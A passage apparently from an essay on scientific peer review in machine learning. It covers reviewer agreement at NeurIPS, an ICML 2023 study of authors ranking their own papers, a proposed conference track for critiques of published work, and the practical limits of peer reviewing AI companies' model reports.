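In 2021 both *a* and *d* were about 23%, so about half of the accepted papers would have changed if the conference had sent all its papers to new reviewers. The figure for 2014 is about 57%. Committees that picked papers at random in 2021 would have disagreed on 2*a*(1 − *a*) of them, or about 35%, so the real committees disagreed about a third less often than chance.

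Cortes and Lawrence found that the 2014 papers' review scores correlated with citations seven years later among rejected papers but not among accepted ones. They concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The experiments did not test whether reviewers find errors, which is what matters most for a company's claims. Two reviewers can agree that a paper is sound and still disagree about whether it is interesting enough for the conference.

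Authors may be better than reviewers at predicting which of their own papers will matter. Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, asked everyone who had submitted more than one paper to ICML in 2023 to rank their own submissions. The rankings came from 1,342 researchers and covered 2,592 papers, of which 1,527 could be matched to citation records for the 16 months from July 2023. The table compares the average citations of each author's best and worst papers, first by the author's own ranking and then by the reviewers' scores.

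| Who judged the papers | Accepted papers, best and worst | Rejected papers, best and worst |
|---|---|---|
| The authors | 27.4 and 13.8 | 12.4 and 6.4 |
| Reviewers, after the authors' replies | 25.6 and 17.6 | 10.0 and 9.2 |
| Reviewers, before the authors' replies | 23.6 and 18.2 | 10.0 and 8.7 |

Only the authors' rankings produced statistically significant differences. Of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations, 17 had been ranked first by at least one author and seven had been rejected by the conference.

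Among accepted papers, however, a single paper may account for much of the authors' advantage. It has 979 citations, the most in the group, and its authors ranked it first, but its final review score was below those of their other submissions. Because the group has 280 authors, this paper can shift an average by about 3.5 citations. By a rough calculation, leaving it out would shrink the citation gap between best and worst papers from 13.5 to about 10 for the authors' rankings, and widen it from 7.9 to about 11 for the final review scores. The reviewers would then look at least as good as the authors. The result for rejected papers is more robust, since no single paper dominates it.

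Authors also tend to promote the work they like best, which could bring it citations whether or not it is better. Su and colleagues controlled for preprint timing and self-citation, but talks and social media posts are harder to adjust for. The rankings also did not affect which papers the conference accepted. If they did, some authors would probably rank their papers strategically.

### Why errors stay in the record

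When a reviewer misses an error, a conference has few ways to correct it. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan et al., 2025) points out that journals have editors who can publish corrections or retract a paper. The large machine learning conferences have no such editors after the event ends, and generally nowhere to attach a correction. They can't make authors withdraw an accepted paper, and authors seldom do so voluntarily. ICLR lets anyone comment on submissions online, but few people read the comments later.

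Researchers who find a mistake also have little to gain from writing it up. Schaeffer and colleagues describe one who found that a new training method had beaten a standard one only because the new method's inventors had set up the standard one badly. He explained this on Twitter but never wrote a paper because he believed other researchers would not value it. Critiques that do get published receive much less attention than the original papers. For example, a respected online journal published a critique of one well-known paper, and the critique has 2% as many citations as the original.

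One of Schaeffer and colleagues' examples is OpenAI's *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020), a paper on training models with people's judgements. It gave a formula for how much a model's behaviour changes when it writes several answers and keeps the best. The paper presented the formula as exact, and later studies relied on it, but it is only an upper limit, often well above the true value. Schaeffer and colleagues know of no attempt to redo those studies. DeepMind's faulty scaling formula also got past conference reviewers, and outsiders corrected it in a preprint.

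Under the proposal, conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR would accept papers that challenge earlier ones, in a section with its own reviewing rules. Reviewers would judge whether a critique is rigorous, addresses a central claim and would change what researchers believe. The original authors could take part in the review, and the conference would link the critique to the paper it criticises. NeurIPS set a precedent when it created a separate track for datasets and benchmarks, partly because the main conference gave people too little reason to work on them.

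Schaeffer and colleagues take up several objections:

- Important critiques already get into the main conference, and one won an award at NeurIPS in 2021. They reply that reviewers are often indifferent to a critique of work they don't care about, and sometimes have ties to the people it criticises.
- A special track could attract petty or hostile papers, or organised campaigns against well-known researchers. They would reject trivial complaints and let the original authors respond.
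- The critiques could themselves be wrong. They give a case in which critics of a defence against attacks on image classifiers found errors in their own experiments and had to revise their claims. Their remedy is stricter review, with more exchanges between the two sides.

The last objection is serious, because the same overworked reviewers would judge the critiques. Schaeffer and colleagues also admit that much of their evidence is anecdotal, and they submitted their own critique as a model for the track. A trial at one conference would be an easy way to find out whether researchers submit good critiques. But the track is designed mainly for papers that conferences have already published, so it would do little about a technical report or system card that never went through a conference.

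### Could reviewers cover the leading models?

The number of papers isn't the main obstacle to peer reviewing company reports. NeurIPS submissions rose from 3,240 in 2017 to 21,575 in 2025, and the conference struggles to find enough qualified reviewers. But the eleven developers that Baack and colleagues studied released only 139 models in 2025, so a report on every one would have added less than 1% to that year's submissions.

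Timing is a harder problem. Conference review takes five or six months, R1 took eight from preprint to publication, and MAI-DxO took sixteen. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025, four months before *Nature* published the paper on the original. In the first week of September 2026, four companies announced new models, and a review of any of them would probably appear after its successor. A company that delayed a launch until review was finished would give its competitors a long head start. Review after release is more realistic, but it comes too late to influence the first headlines.

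Secrecy is a bigger obstacle to peer review for some companies than for others. DeepSeek gave its model away, so it lost little by explaining how the model was made. Kambhampati said that the company "basically showed its hand". OpenAI, by contrast, would not even disclose GPT-4's size. A journal could show confidential details only to referees, much as some companies give government institutes access to models before release, but readers would then have to trust the referees' verdict without seeing the evidence. *Nature* accepted the R1 paper without the training data, so reviewers of closed models would have to decide how much more missing information to accept.

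Cost limits what referees can check. Repeating R1's reinforcement learning would cost about $294,000 in computing at DeepSeek's assumed price, even with the base model available for free, and referees are unpaid. They could rerun a benchmark for far less, but independent evaluators are better equipped to do that. Referees are more useful for requesting missing information, as they did with R1's data and safety tests, and for questioning whether a comparison is fair.

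Companies could therefore submit their testing methods for review instead of each new model. Referees would examine how a company chooses its benchmarks, sets up rival models and measures dangerous abilities, and the company would use the approved method for every release until it changed something important. Referees could use the reporting standard for weapons tests as a list of what to ask for. One review would cover several models and reveal fewer secrets about how the company trains them. The method would need frequent updates, though, because benchmarks such as OSWorld 2.0 can change within months.
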